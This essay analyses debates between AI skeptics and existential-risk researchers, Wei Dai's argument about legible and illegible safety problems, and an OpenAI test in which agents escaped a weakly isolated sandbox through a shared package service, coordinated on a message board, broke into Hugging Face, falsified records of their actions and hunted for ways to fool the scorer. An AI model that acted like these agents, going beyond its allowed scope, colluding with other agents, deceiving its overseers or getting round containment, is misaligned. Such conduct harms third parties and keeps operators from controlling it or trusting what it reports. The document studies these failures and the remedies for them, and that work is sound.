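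Kasirzadeh argues that legislators can write rules about failures they can observe without first deciding whether superintelligence is possible. Societies can agree that autonomous vehicles should obey speed limits, she writes, even if they may never agree on the probability of extinction. She recommends a confidential database of near misses like the one in aviation. She answers the objection that today's fixes won't work on superintelligence by arguing that aircraft safety also developed gradually, as people learned from failures. This is a good answer as long as people survive each failure and can act on what they learned, but existential-risk researchers doubt that they would.

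### Salvaggio's case for keeping skeptics in the debate

In an October 2025 essay, Eryk Salvaggio accepts that believers and doubters "have to work together" on policy, but he also objects to how they reach agreement. In the meetings he describes, people who raise doubts about superintelligence first apologize for sounding like skeptics, which seems to make them more credible. If that is typical, an apparent consensus may partly reflect what people felt able to say.

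Salvaggio also thinks the choice of words affects how people use the technology. When a model misbehaves, one camp describes a system failure and another describes a deceptive machine. The first description lowers people's trust in the system, while the second makes it sound powerful. He considers unearned faith in brittle systems one of the greatest risks of AI. Sunstein's method suggests a partial remedy. Investigators can report that an agent deleted files after its user told it not to, without deciding whether the agent was scheming or broken.

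His complaint about corporate power is harder to accommodate. He writes that nobody at a conference on artificial general intelligence wants to discuss the Chevrolet Corvair, a car whose design outpaced its safety and led to changes in how companies build cars. Software companies increasingly leave customers to judge whether a product is safe enough, and he wants developers to be held accountable for that. Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) make a similar argument for the campaign group AlgorithmWatch in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, although they say they take long-term risks seriously. Both could support independent testing, but they would probably reject an agreement that replaced liability with testing.

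### The argument addressed to people who fear superintelligence

People concerned with AI safety, like skeptics, sometimes neglect ordinary safeguards. In January 2026, a post on LessWrong, a forum popular with existential-risk researchers, criticized some of them for letting coding agents run without restrictions. The post, *--dangerously-skip-permissions*, is named after the Claude Code setting that turns off permission requests.

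The author answers three excuses, two of which are that current agents haven't caused a catastrophe and that agents are too useful to restrict. The author accepts the first but warns that models improve every few months, so users who never decide which risks they will accept may end up taking much larger ones. In response to the second, the author thinks users should put hard limits on the damage an agent can do, then get as much work out of it as possible within those limits.

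The last excuse comes from the fear of superintelligence. According to this reasoning, permissions make no difference, because a model too weak to preserve and improve itself can't cause a catastrophe even with free access to the internet, and no restriction will hold a model that is strong enough to do so. The author traces this reasoning to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which expects a sudden and deadly leap in capabilities, and concedes that the version in the post is something of a strawman but thinks the attitude is common.

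The reasoning fails because it leaves out everything between a harmless model and an unstoppable one. An agent between those extremes might steal data or money if its user gave it free access, but a decent sandbox might stop it. The author compares the situation to asbestos in the roof, which people should remove even if a nuclear power is threatening their country.

The post is one person's observation and doesn't show how common the habit is. Still, the comments are a small example of people supporting safeguards for different reasons. One reader hadn't seen anyone argue that generous permissions would doom humanity, but expected them to wreck computers and leak private information. Another turned permission requests off but ran the agent inside an isolated container. This setup seems to satisfy the author's main demand without the tedious approvals.

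### Where support for each measure ends

Skeptics and existential-risk researchers have reasons to support all four measures below, although few people on either side would accept every entry.

| Measure | A skeptic's reason | An existential-risk researcher's reason | Where support ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sandboxing | It limits the cost of mistakes and hijacking | It limits what a misaligned agent can reach | Skeptics stop when a stronger sandbox costs more than the losses they expect; researchers object if it replaces work on alignment |
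| Incident reporting | It shows which failures are common and who caused them | It can give early warning of deception or escape | Skeptics may resist reporting odd behavior that harmed nobody; researchers won't accept a clean record as proof of safety |
| Independent testing | It checks what companies claim about their products | It can look for dangerous abilities and hidden aims | The sides disagree about which tests matter and what a pass proves |
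| Release thresholds | They keep unreliable products away from customers | They can stop a dangerous model while people still control it | The sides have to choose a number |

Support for sandboxing is broad, but not everyone who supports it thinks it is enough. "AI as Normal Technology" argues that control without alignment is sufficient, which is one of the theses the AI Futures Project rejects. Its members can therefore support every sandbox a skeptic proposes and still object when the skeptic says nothing more is needed.

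People who agree about the danger still disagree about when to withhold a model. Kapoor and colleagues grant that slowing down can provide valuable time. But they expect highly capable models to stay widely available, in which case one company withholding a model protects people only until another releases something similar. Someone who thinks the next model could lead to permanent loss of control would still want the release stopped, and would try to stop the other company too. People's views on extinction don't fully predict their positions, though, since Gary Marcus, a skeptic, also calls for slowing down.

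### An agent that passes every test

Suppose a company has built an agent to manage customers' email and cloud accounts. The agent completes 3,000 test tasks without a severe failure and resists 3,000 attempts at prompt injection. A skeptic and an existential-risk researcher helped choose the tests, and both accept the results. If the runs are independent and resemble real use, the two can be 95% confident that the rate of severe failures is below about 1 in 1,000. They must now advise the company on whether to release the agent.

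The skeptic is satisfied. The researcher is worried that the agent has an aim its developers didn't intend, and that it behaves well because it can tell when people are testing it. Before the tests, the skeptic put the chance of this at 1 in 100,000 and the researcher put it at 1 in 20. (All the figures in this example are invented.)

An agent hiding such an aim would try to pass these tests, so it would pass about as often as an honest one. By Bayes' rule, a result that is equally likely either way shouldn't change anyone's estimate. The skeptic's estimate stays at 1 in 100,000 and the researcher's at 1 in 20, and neither has made a mistake. In practice, a misaligned agent could slip up, so passing might count slightly in the agent's favor, but not enough to bring the two estimates together.

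The researcher and the skeptic could agree on a better test. For example, an audit might detect a hidden aim 80% of the time and never flag an honest agent. If an agent passed, the researcher's estimate of the chance that it has a hidden aim would fall to about 1 in 100, and the skeptic's to about 1 in 500,000. The two estimates would still differ by a factor of thousands.

They also need to decide how low the estimate has to be. One simple rule is to release the agent if the expected benefit is larger than the expected damage:

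*p* × *D* < *B*, or *p* < *B* / *D*,

where *p* is the chance of a hidden aim, *D* is the average damage it would cause, and *B* is the benefit of releasing the agent now. Both put the benefit at $1 billion. The skeptic thinks a hidden aim would lead to something like a very bad data breach, costing $10 billion, and so would release the agent at any chance below 1 in 10. The researcher's average includes a small chance of permanent catastrophe and comes to $10 trillion, so the researcher's limit is 1 in 10,000. Even if the skeptic adopted the researcher's original estimate of 1 in 20, the skeptic would still release the agent.

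The researcher would need the agent to pass four such audits in a row, assuming the audits are independent. They may not be, because an agent that recognizes one audit as a test might well recognize the next. The skeptic sees no need for any audit. If the company would otherwise release the agent immediately, a perfect audit would prevent an expected loss of $100,000 on the skeptic's figures and $500 billion on the researcher's. An audit that costs $10 million would therefore be worth the money only on the researcher's figures.

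Stix and Maas anticipated this kind of difficulty. They observe that people disagree about how likely a harm must be to justify far-reaching action, and about whether today's failures are small versions of future ones. Agreeing to run a test doesn't resolve either disagreement.

The company could release the agent gradually, starting with 1% of customers, keeping every action reversible and publishing any incidents. This would limit the damage from ordinary faults and show how the agent handles real work. It would reassure the researcher less, because an agent waiting for wider access would also behave well with 1% of customers. A gradual release isn't possible if the company publishes the model for anyone to download, because it can't take the model back.

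The skeptic and the researcher could also bargain over the number of audits. Drivers obey speed limits without agreeing on how much risk is acceptable, because a government chose a figure that most people can tolerate. The skeptic and the researcher might likewise settle on two audits. The skeptic would then have paid for two tests that seemed pointless, and the researcher would still put the chance of a hidden aim at about 1 in 500, roughly 20 times the researcher's limit. A government can also correct a bad speed limit after counting the crashes, whereas the researcher fears a failure after which nobody could make corrections. The compromise might last for a while, but both would have a reason to reopen it as soon as a competitor released a similar agent without an audit.

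## The view that fixing visible problems makes dangerous AI seem safe

Some people who fear extinction from AI think that repairing a system's visible faults could do harm. If those faults are what keeps a company from releasing a dangerous system, repairing them removes its reason to wait. The skeptic and the researcher who advised on the email agent disagreed about how much testing it needed, but neither thought that repairing its faults could do harm.

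### Wei Dai's argument

Wei Dai (2025), in *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems*, made this case in a short post on LessWrong that November. Dai is a computer engineer known for work on cryptography and has written about AI safety for many years. The argument has four premises:

1. Some safety problems are "legible", meaning that company leaders and policymakers can recognize them. These people are unlikely to deploy an AI, or let others deploy it, while such a problem appears unsolved.
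2. Solving the legible problems therefore brings forward the date when somebody deploys very powerful AI.
3. Other problems are "illegible", because they are obscure, hard to understand or in a common blind spot. Leaders may well go ahead even if nobody has solved these.
4. An earlier date leaves less time to solve the illegible problems.

Dai concludes that work on highly legible problems has low or even negative expected value for reducing existential risk, much like work that makes AI more capable. Dai considers making illegible problems legible the most useful work, ahead of trying to solve them directly, because developers are unlikely to adopt the solution to a problem they don't understand.

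The same research can therefore turn from helpful to harmful. If someone persuades leaders that a problem is real, solving it may then speed up deployment while other problems stay hidden. Dai accepts this and thinks organizations worried about existential risk should be ready to change direction when it happens.

The post gives no examples of either kind of problem. When a reader asked for some, Dai replied that the problem most likely to delay a release was probably "wokeness" at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, and at most other companies a model that helped terrorists build bioweapons or expressed a wish to cause human extinction. Dai had left out illegible problems because most readers would not understand them or would dismiss them. *Problems I've Tried to Legibilize*, posted a few days later, lists such problems, including dangers from the way people and AI systems interact and the possibility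 of influencing universes vastly larger than our own.

Neither the post nor that reply mentions prompt injection or reliability, so applying the argument to them is an inference. The inference is natural because both problems are already visible. Company leaders are very unlikely to overlook a deleted database, and Britain's cybersecurity agency publishes advice on prompt injection.

### How much depends on the release date

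The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose researchers have a 30% chance of solving the hidden problems within two years and a 60% chance within five. The visible problems take either two years or five to fix, depending on how many people work on them.

| When the company releases its system | Chance that the hidden problems are solved by then, if visible fixes take two years | The same chance, if visible fixes take five years |
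|---|---|---|
| As soon as it has fixed the visible problems | 30% | 60% |
| After two years, whatever happens | 30% | 30% |

Finishing the fixes early halves the chance of a safe release if the company is waiting for them before it releases the system. If the release date is fixed regardless, finishing early doesn't lower that chance, and the system at least has fewer visible faults.

Usually nobody knows which kind of company they are dealing with. Let *q* be the probability that the company would wait, and let *v* be the chance that the visible problem, if still there at release, would cause an existential catastrophe by itself. The quick fix costs 30 percentage points if the company would have waited. If it wouldn't have, the fix gains 30 × *v* points, because it protects releases that would otherwise have been safe. So the quick fix does more harm than good when

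*q* > *v* / (1 + *v*).

For a *v* of 10%, that threshold is about 9%, so someone who cared only about extinction could oppose the quick fix even if they were 90% sure that the company wouldn't wait for it. This result depends mostly on the three-year delay.

If the chance of solving the hidden problems rises steadily between the second year and the fifth, each year of delay adds 10 percentage points to that chance, and each month adds less than one. The threshold rises from 9% to about 78% for a fix that brings release forward by only a month. The argument is therefore much stronger for a problem that could block a release for years than for one that a company would patch in a few weeks.

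### How readers responded

The argument was popular on LessWrong, where it passed 200 points in the site's voting and the person who picked it out for wider attention called it simple, obvious and new. A commenter on *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems* on the Effective Altruism Forum agreed that making crucial hidden problems legible is "robustly high value". Others thought safety researchers already reasoned this way, and one pointed to a 2023 talk by researcher Buck Shlegeris. Another reader said the post had slightly reduced how much they cared about protecting against AI-related chemical, biological and nuclear threats. That change is harmful if the argument is wrong, because those threats could kill a great many people without any hidden problem.

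John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, agreed with part of the conclusion for a different reason. He worried more about work on legible problems making the illegible ones worse than about unfounded confidence. He was also suspicious of any argument that people shouldn't make a straightforward improvement because others will respond badly to it. Dai answered that the case against making AI more capable has the same form, since a capable system also does harm only if somebody deploys it too early or fails to secure it. Wentworth thought capabilities research was more directly dangerous.

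The thread also contains a Gemini 2.5 Pro summary that attributes a supportive comment to Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the "AI 2027" writers, and a critical one to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent proponent of the extinction argument. The person who posted the summary presented it as a hallucination, and no comment in the discussion matches either description, so the summary is not evidence of what Kokotajlo or Yudkowsky thinks.

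### Companies release systems with known flaws

Several readers rejected the first premise. One, who called it the "halt assumption", noted that the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with xAI about a week after the company's chatbot, Grok, called itself "MechaHitler". Another said rushed releases began when software moved from CDs to servers and companies could fix faults afterward. A third expected competition to push leaders into deploying a system even if someone had shown them a 20% chance of catastrophe.

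Dai replied that the argument still works if "legible" problems are replaced with problems that hold up deployment. This keeps the argument valid, but it then applies to far fewer problems. Prompt injection clearly isn't one of them, since Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 even though an automated attacker could still break almost half of the coding scenarios in its tests. For prompt injection, *q* looks close to zero, and quicker fixes would lose little or no time.

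A company may also lower its standard instead of delaying. *Ryan Greenblatt's Shortform* describes how Anthropic changed its security requirements about a week before announcing that it had put the required protections in place. After the change, the company no longer had to protect a model from theft by employees with any access to the systems that process it. Anthropic called the change minor, but Greenblatt wasn't sure, because outsiders didn't know how many employees had that access.

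Leaders do sometimes hold a system back. In April 2026, Anthropic considered its newest model too dangerous to release. The assumption that leaders will do this seems more plausible for abilities that could help someone do enormous damage, as in Dai's bioweapons example, than for an agent's everyday faults. *Want to win the AGI race?* presents a similar link between safety and progress as a benefit, arguing that solving alignment could be worth a lot of money and help the US beat China. Dai's argument gives existential-risk researchers a reason to be alarmed by that prospect.

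The argument applies better to prompt injection when it is about what a model can access, though Dai doesn't make this version. Unsolved attacks may not delay a model, but they discourage careful companies from giving it access to email, payments and administrative accounts. If developers solved prompt injection, those companies would probably grant more access, and an agent with a hidden aim could then do more damage. Anthropic's auto mode is a small example of better safeguards reducing human checking. But the human checks it replaced caught few dangerous commands, and some users had already turned them off. Careless users also grant access without waiting for better defenses.

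### Partly visible problems

Dai acknowledges that legibility is a matter of degree and divides problems into two groups only for simplicity, but the simplification matters. One reader suggested that trying to solve a partly legible problem is a good way to make it more legible. Another observed that if attacks on models keep succeeding and defenses keep failing, the published results support a more cautious policy.

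Prompt injection gives this reply some support. The lack of a complete fix hasn't stopped developers, but official advice now warns buyers about it.

Progress on one part of a problem can also make the rest harder to see. A manager who saw only Fable 5.1's very low attack success rate on the public benchmark might think the problem was nearly solved, without learning how much better the automated attacker did. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) describes a similar pattern in AI safety as a whole. More capable models are better aligned on several measures, but the improvement hasn't kept up with the higher stakes, and making models resist deliberate attacks remains an unsolved problem.

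Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* gives more direct evidence of false reassurance. It reports that current systems often oversell their work, fail to mention problems and claim to have finished when they haven't, mostly on larger and harder tasks. Yet many people, especially employees of AI companies, believe these systems are really trying to do what they are supposed to. The report is based on one researcher's experience, not a measured rate. If that experience is typical, good behavior on easy tasks is misleading the people best placed to notice these problems.

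### Whether visible work helps with hidden problems

The oldest reply predates Dai's post and comes from the debate over reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, people rate a model's answers, and training makes highly rated answers more likely. Paul Christiano argues in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* that researchers can hardly make progress on harder alignment problems before implementing basic solutions. He adds that few people will care that RLHF can't fix some speculative problem if nobody has tried RLHF or observed the problem.

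Wentworth gives RLHF as his main example of work on visible problems that makes hidden ones worse. The worry is that a model trained on people's ratings learns to look good to the raters, possibly by hiding its faults. Dai responds to Christiano by asking whether even less legible problems would be safer and more valuable to work on.

In the illustrative model, Christiano's reply means that early fixes raise the 30% chance. They would have to double it to make up for three lost years, which is a lot to expect from work on prompt injection. That work has at least made one hidden problem easier to see, because designs such as CaMeL include the explicit assumption that the model writing the plan can be trusted.

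*Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* gives a reason to expect less from fixing visible problems. People can still check most of what current models do by reading a record of their actions, sometimes with another model's help. The hard problem is overseeing systems whose actions are too complex for people to understand, and success with systems that people can check is little evidence that this problem can be solved.

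Another reader of *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems* thought the best time to work on a danger is when it has just become visible, because researchers can then reproduce it and test solutions. Dai had assumed that visible and illegible problems were equally tractable when comparing work on them. But visible problems are usually easier to make progress on, so the comparison favors illegible problems more than it should.

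### The harm that unfixed agents do now

In this argument, Dai counts only existential risk. Anyone who also cares about ordinary losses has to count the PocketOS and Replit databases that agents deleted. There is less evidence of actual harm from prompt injection, but a company would be unwise to wait for a theft before defending itself.

Leaving such faults alone would make sense only if it gave people more time to solve the hidden problems, and so far developers have released agents despite the faults. Customers would bear the losses without any such delay. Dai is advising people on what to work on, and doesn't ask companies to leave their agents insecure.

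The same difficulty arose in the case that prompted the post. Dai had felt uneasy on hearing that the philosopher Joe Carlsmith was joining Anthropic, where Carlsmith said he would help design Claude's character and the document that sets out how it should behave. A reader replied that Anthropic was extremely unlikely to delay a model over a poor document, so without Carlsmith the document would be worse and dangerous AI would arrive just as soon.

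One commenter pointed out that a catastrophe could begin before release, during testing or even training. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were still being tested, so a stronger sandbox would have been useful regardless of how it affected the release date.

### How this differs from safetywashing

In *Safetywashing*, Ren and colleagues (2024) compared dozens of models' scores on common safety benchmarks with the models' general capabilities and the computing power used to train them. Many of the safety scores were highly correlated with capability, so a developer could report progress on safety when it had only built a more capable model.

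Suppose the success rate of prompt injection falls from 10% to 1%. If it fell only because the new model is more capable, Ren and colleagues would object to presenting the drop as a separate achievement in safety. Dai's concern would apply even if the drop came entirely from safety research, as long as it led to earlier deployment. A better benchmark would address the first objection but not the second. Both can apply at once if leaders see a score that mostly reflects capability and conclude that a problem has gone away.

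An improvement can still be useful when the correlation is high, since customers benefit from a lower attack rate whatever caused it. Ren and colleagues also note that a low correlation doesn't show that a benchmark is good. Their results cover chat models from 2024 or earlier, so they can't show which of today's agent benchmarks are flawed by a high correlation. At least one of the Princeton reliability metrics, the Brier score, has this flaw to some degree.

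### Making hidden problems visible

Dai's recommendation has proved less controversial than the warning about legible work. Forethought's *Could AI help solve philosophy*, an interview with Dai, describes illegible problems as crucial issues that "aren't on almost anyone's radar". In *Problems I've Tried to Legibilize*, Dai suggests that it might be more effective to convince decision-makers that important problems they can't see probably exist. They would then know not to base a release decision only on the problems they can see. The advice is sensible but hard to turn into a rule, because no test can show that all the hidden problems are gone.

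Anthropic's blackmail experiments made a hidden problem visible. Willison (2026) quotes a member of the company's alignment-science team, who said the point was to have "something to describe to policymakers" that would make misalignment feel real. Anthropic then greatly reduced the behavior in its own models. But one training method it tried improved the test score and little else, which is the kind of false reassurance Dai fears. The researchers detected this only because they had kept some audits separate from the training.

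## The Hugging Face break-in: failed containment or loss of control?

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing left their sandbox and broke into Hugging Face. The break-in accidentally made misalignment visible, which Anthropic's blackmail experiments had done on purpose. Many security engineers blame a badly built sandbox. Some existential-risk researchers are more worried that the agents recognized the limits of their task and helped one another get around them.

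### What happened

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can turn a software flaw into a working attack. According to OpenAI's technical report of August 26, the company switched off the filters that normally block dangerous hacking because it wanted to measure its models' full hacking ability. The agents also ran without the standing instructions and separate reviewer model that OpenAI uses in its products. Most used an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. The rest used GPT-5.6 Sol.

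The sandbox separated the agents from the internet and from each other, but they could all reach one shared service that supplied software packages. In May, an agent in training needed a file it couldn't get. It left a note in the shared service asking other agents to upload the file, and others began leaving notes too. By the end of the month, agents had used the service to reach the internet, and an OpenAI team had observed some of this. On June 27, a security alert led staff to an ExploitGym run in which agents were exchanging messages and probing the network. The on-call staff advised that nobody needed to stop it.

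On July 4, the agents' traffic crashed the service, and investigators then found that agents had taken administrator control of it. OpenAI rebuilt the service, closed the routes it knew about, and restarted its hacking tests on July 7. By the end of July 8, agents had reached the internet again and set up a new message board.

*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) gives the fullest account of the next five days. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, and Greenblatt was on contract from Redwood Research. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. About 1,200 of them used the main message board, where they posted more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face. According to OpenAI, the agents ran their own code on 41 workers in Hugging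 Face's live data-processing system, gained administrator-level access to a group of its servers, and downloaded four private code repositories. Changes to the public models that Hugging Face hosts could have done much more damage, but *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that the company had found no sign of any.

Hugging Face noticed the break-in before OpenAI did. It locked the agents out on July 13 and disclosed the break-in on July 16. On July 17, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the intruder had affected OpenAI's data. An alert about activity in OpenAI's own systems started a new investigation on July 19, and on July 20 OpenAI realized that its agents were probably the intruder.

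By then the agents had also gained control of some of OpenAI's research infrastructure. In a separate test on July 19, a different unreleased model found material that earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain administrator access. OpenAI says none of this affected customer data.

### What the agents were after

The records that Wijk and colleagues examined show that at least two agents recognized that the attack was unauthorized. One wrote in its chain of thought, the working text that a model produces before it acts, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Another acknowledged that the attack was out of scope but gave reasons for continuing: "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." These records contradict a July report in Fortune (2026) that the agents might not have considered their work cheating.

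A few agents held back. One refused to join because it judged the activity malicious. Another vetoed a plan to email a real researcher asking for access to data, and the agent that had proposed the plan dropped it. But such concerns rarely changed what agents did. Wijk and colleagues found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, but none of them did.

The second agent was probably right that its task was impossible. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 (22%) that no OpenAI model has ever solved. These unsolved tasks made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed there as a solved one.

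The agents attacked Hugging Face to look for files that might show how the scoring program worked. They did not need to find the answers there, because they had worked out how to produce them within hours of setting up the board. But they believed that the program would also check whether they had used the intended method, and they were looking for ways to fool it. OpenAI had never set up such a check, so the agents could have passed without attacking anyone.

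OpenAI's report, published the same day, still describes the attack as an attempt to steal solutions. Both motives were present. An AI classifier found that, of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, 97 were interested in the scoring program and 89 in solutions or records of earlier attempts. METR's account seems better because it explains why agents that could already produce the answers kept going.

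The agents also tried to falsify the records of their own actions. About 7% of the transcripts contain falsified entries, though the ones Wijk and colleagues found were small and obvious tests. The agents were mostly trying to deceive the automated scorer and rarely wrote about deceiving people.

### How much METR could find out

Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI with about 1,300 transcripts, which were often millions of tokens long. They could trace 93 of 100 randomly chosen messages to the exact action that sent them, so they have a good picture of who was involved. Their account of why agents acted is less certain. For example, when they scanned for agents that recognized they were doing something unintended, they checked only 10 to 30 transcripts. They found strong evidence that this recognition was common, but they can't say how many of the 700 attackers had it.

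The investigators also had to let GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading, although agents running that model had taken part in the attack. It made errors, and it often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. The investigators didn't catch it lying but weren't confident they would have noticed if it had. According to Mother Jones, Greenblatt had no strong reason to suspect sabotage this time but expects that to change with future models.

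OpenAI and METR agreed on seven questions for the investigation, and OpenAI limited it to June 26 to July 13, which excluded the later compromise of OpenAI's own systems. The investigation also didn't cover how effective OpenAI's safeguards were, how the behavior arose in training, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. The investigators couldn't run the main research model themselves. OpenAI could remove confidential information from their report, although they say that any removal important to their conclusions was disclosed. METR took no payment, but it used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. Wijk and colleagues admit that their wish not to discourage other companies from inviting investigators in affected some of their editorial decisions.

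These limits matter most for predicting what the agents might do next. The outside inquiry is good evidence that agents cooperated in a serious attack, but it can't show whether they would have resisted a determined attempt to shut them down.

### The case against the sandbox

In *The Hugging Face Incident Is Not an AI Story*, the security engineer Marius Horatau (2026) calls the break-in a major operational security failure. He points out that OpenAI put agents in separate containers but then connected them all to a service with internet access. Many of the agents used the same login, so the service couldn't tell them apart. The agents needed no hacking skill to start the first message board, because any group of users with write access to a shared store can use it to communicate.

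Horatau criticizes OpenAI for not designing for a hostile model. Browser makers, by contrast, assume that an attacker will eventually get through a sandbox, so they add further barriers and monitoring. OpenAI gave a persistent model with strong hacking skills a weak sandbox and, in his view, shouldn't have been surprised when the model exploited the gaps. OpenAI also cleaned up poorly, leaving behind what another model needed to repeat the compromise.

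This is a strong criticism, and OpenAI concedes much of it. Other experts had reached similar conclusions in July. Stephen Casper of Harvard told Stokel-Walker that the test appeared to be neither well sandboxed nor well monitored. Joshua Saxe, who used to work on AI security at Meta, thought OpenAI should have disconnected the test from the outside world, though he acknowledged not knowing the details.

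Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity professor at the University of Surrey, goes further and denies that the system went rogue. "It was asked to do something, and it did it," he told Stokel-Walker, adding that it did so by cheating. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organization Apollo Research, replied in the same article that hacking another company was clearly not an acceptable way to do the task. Hobbhahn's argument is stronger. The agents were told to use one particular flaw and that other approaches would fail. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) also describes their actions as misaligned with the goals of their tasks. Woodward is right that the test gave the agents their overall aim, but they broke an explicit restriction on how to pursue it.

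### The case for taking it as a warning

Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR investigators, is less frightened by the sandbox than by the agents themselves. In a post quoted in Platformer's *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought*, she writes that the incident feels "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". She cites the number of agents, how well they cooperated, how ambitious and long-lasting their unintended goals were, and how willing they were to deceive. She thinks another jump of that size could lead agents to try to keep a hidden operation running inside an AI company. They could then bring later, more capable models into it and disable the monitoring that might expose them.

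Cotra expected agents to be able to set up such an operation within six months, or by about the end of February 2027. Her 50% is a judgment about how close the incident came, not the probability of a takeover, and there is no scale for measuring that closeness. The remaining steps may also be harder than those the agents have taken. The agents were trying to pass a test, and there is little sign that they planned to outlast it or to deceive the people running it. But the model that reused what earlier agents had left behind on July 19 did, in a small way, continue their work, which is one of the steps in her scenario. There is no evidence that the earlier agents intended this.

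Jack Clark, a co-founder of OpenAI's main rival, Anthropic, writes in *Import AI 471* that the agents' selflessness alarms him most. He worries that AI systems are better than people at coordinating and also much faster. Agents did volunteer for experiments that would probably end their chance of passing, because the results might help the others. But many of these volunteers had little time left or believed they had already spoiled their scores, so they weren't giving up much. "Our own utility maybe already near zero," one wrote before agreeing. However, that agent still had a large budget, and other agents had pressed it to go ahead.

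OpenAI itself called the break-in a "warning shot", according to the Los Angeles Times. Some people found the limited damage reassuring. Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident* compares this to deciding that a cancer isn't serious because its first symptom is a mild cough. The comparison works if the danger grows as models improve, which Cotra and Clark expect. It doesn't show how quickly the danger will grow or whether defenses will improve as fast.

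The July agents clearly acted against their operators' intentions, but it is harder to judge whether this was loss of control. That also requires that people can't reliably stop the agents. For several days nobody at OpenAI stopped them, mainly because nobody there understood what was happening. Once OpenAI understood, it ended the tests and shut down the models. The incident therefore belongs toward the mild end of the scale that Stix and others proposed, since people could still interrupt the agents and the harm was limited. It would have been much more serious if the agents had known that people were trying to stop them and had prevented it.

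Gary Marcus, in *OpenAI's disconcerting hack of HuggingFace*, takes a position between Horatau's and Cotra's. He wrote in July that the system "was just trying to cheat on a test" and hadn't developed a motive or set itself a high-level goal. He also noted that OpenAI had switched off its usual protections. But he expects more similar incidents, because attackers and models can get past every guardrail anyone has built. He wants companies to slow down or pause until they have better security and safety, and he thinks only legal liability will make them do it.

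METR's findings complicate Marcus's first claim, since nobody assigned the agents to help strangers pass their tests. But almost everything the agents did served the test in some way, so he is right about their highest-level goal. His policy conclusion doesn't depend on this, because someone can doubt that AI will ever seek power and still think a company that can't contain its own tests should slow down.

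### Facts that any explanation has to fit

Some of the evidence fits the engineering explanation best, and some is very hard to explain without looking at how OpenAI trained the agents.

| Fact | If the main problem was containment | If the main problem was the agents' aims |
|---|---|---|
| All the agents could reach one badly isolated service | This gave them both a meeting place and a way out | Better-behaved agents would have used it only to install software |
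| Agents joined the attack after recognizing that it was out of scope | A good sandbox assumes that its occupants may do this | They understood the limit and it didn't stop them |
| Agents had cheated in training on tasks unrelated to security | The hacking test can't have caused this | Training had rewarded cheating |
| Agents helped others with no benefit to their own task | The message board made this possible | Training in teamwork probably carried over to agents they were not meant to work with |

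OpenAI found the earlier cheating when it looked back through the research model's training. In one exercise, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It found a way to access the original and copied it, and the training process rewarded it. In another, an agent had to change the time on a social media post but had no tool for doing so, so it took control of the computer and changed the time that way. OpenAI found that cheating and attempts to probe the surrounding system became more common as training went on.

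This evidence is the hardest for a pure engineering account to explain. If the agents had misbehaved only on a hacking test with the safeguards off, Horatau could reasonably say that OpenAI got what it asked for. But an instruction to edit the time on a post isn't a request for a break-in. OpenAI calls the July incident an "outlier scenario" with a rare combination of causes. The combination may have been rare, but the causes weren't new. Agents had been passing unauthorized messages since May and had earned rewards for going out of bounds.

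Horatau can answer that an engineer doesn't need to know why an occupant is hostile. This is the main advantage of his approach, and it also made Timothy B. Lee's argument attractive. But the approach gives little help in predicting where else the same agents will misbehave.

### What would have prevented it

One way to analyze the causes is to change one thing at a time and ask whether the attack would still have happened.

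If OpenAI had given each agent its own package service with no route to the internet, the agents could not have used it to find each other or get out, and this attack would probably not have happened. That isn't certain, because the agents were good at finding unknown flaws. The repairs in early July are a partial test. OpenAI closed the known routes, and agents found another within about a day of the restart. Horatau could fairly object that OpenAI had kept the flawed design and repaired only some of the holes, so the episode shows the weakness of patching rather than of good isolation. It also shows that the agents still tended to look for a way out after the repairs.

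If the sandbox had been just as weak, but the agents had stopped when they recognized that something was out of scope, they wouldn't have attacked Hugging Face. A human hacker who got control of one agent could still have used the weak service, though, and any outsider who found Hugging Face's own flaws could still have exploited them.

The improvement in the agents' behavior would have to be very large. OpenAI reports that using the instructions and software from its products can make agents more than 100 times less likely to compromise outside systems during ExploitGym. If a 100-fold reduction applied evenly to the roughly 700 attackers, about seven would remain. One agent found both the first working Hugging Face credentials and the first way to read files on Hugging Face's servers, then shared them with the rest. Seven agents might therefore have been enough to start the attack, though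 probably not to carry it as far.

Better monitoring might have stopped it too. OpenAI says the system it now uses to read agents' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. That is plausible, since the agents wrote openly about what they were doing. But an alert would have helped only if staff knew to act on it, and when they received one on June 27, they found the message board and let the run continue.

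Both weak isolation and the agents' willingness were therefore necessary for the attack, so it makes little sense to ask which was the real cause. It is more useful to ask what risk remains if a company fixes only one of them. In an example with invented numbers, there is a 50% chance that a company's agents try to break out in a given year and a 40% chance that they succeed if they try, so the chance of a breakout is 20%. There is also a 10% chance that a human hacker tries to exploit the same weakness, with the same 40% chance of success. If the agents are willing to break rules, there is a 20% chance that they do serious damage using access the company deliberately gave them. Better isolation cuts the success rate of breakouts and hacks to a tenth of its original level, and better training does the same to the agents' willingness.

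| What the company improves | Agents break out | A hacker uses the same weakness | Agents misuse access they were given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 20% | 4% | 10% |
| Isolation only | 2% | 0.4% | 10% |
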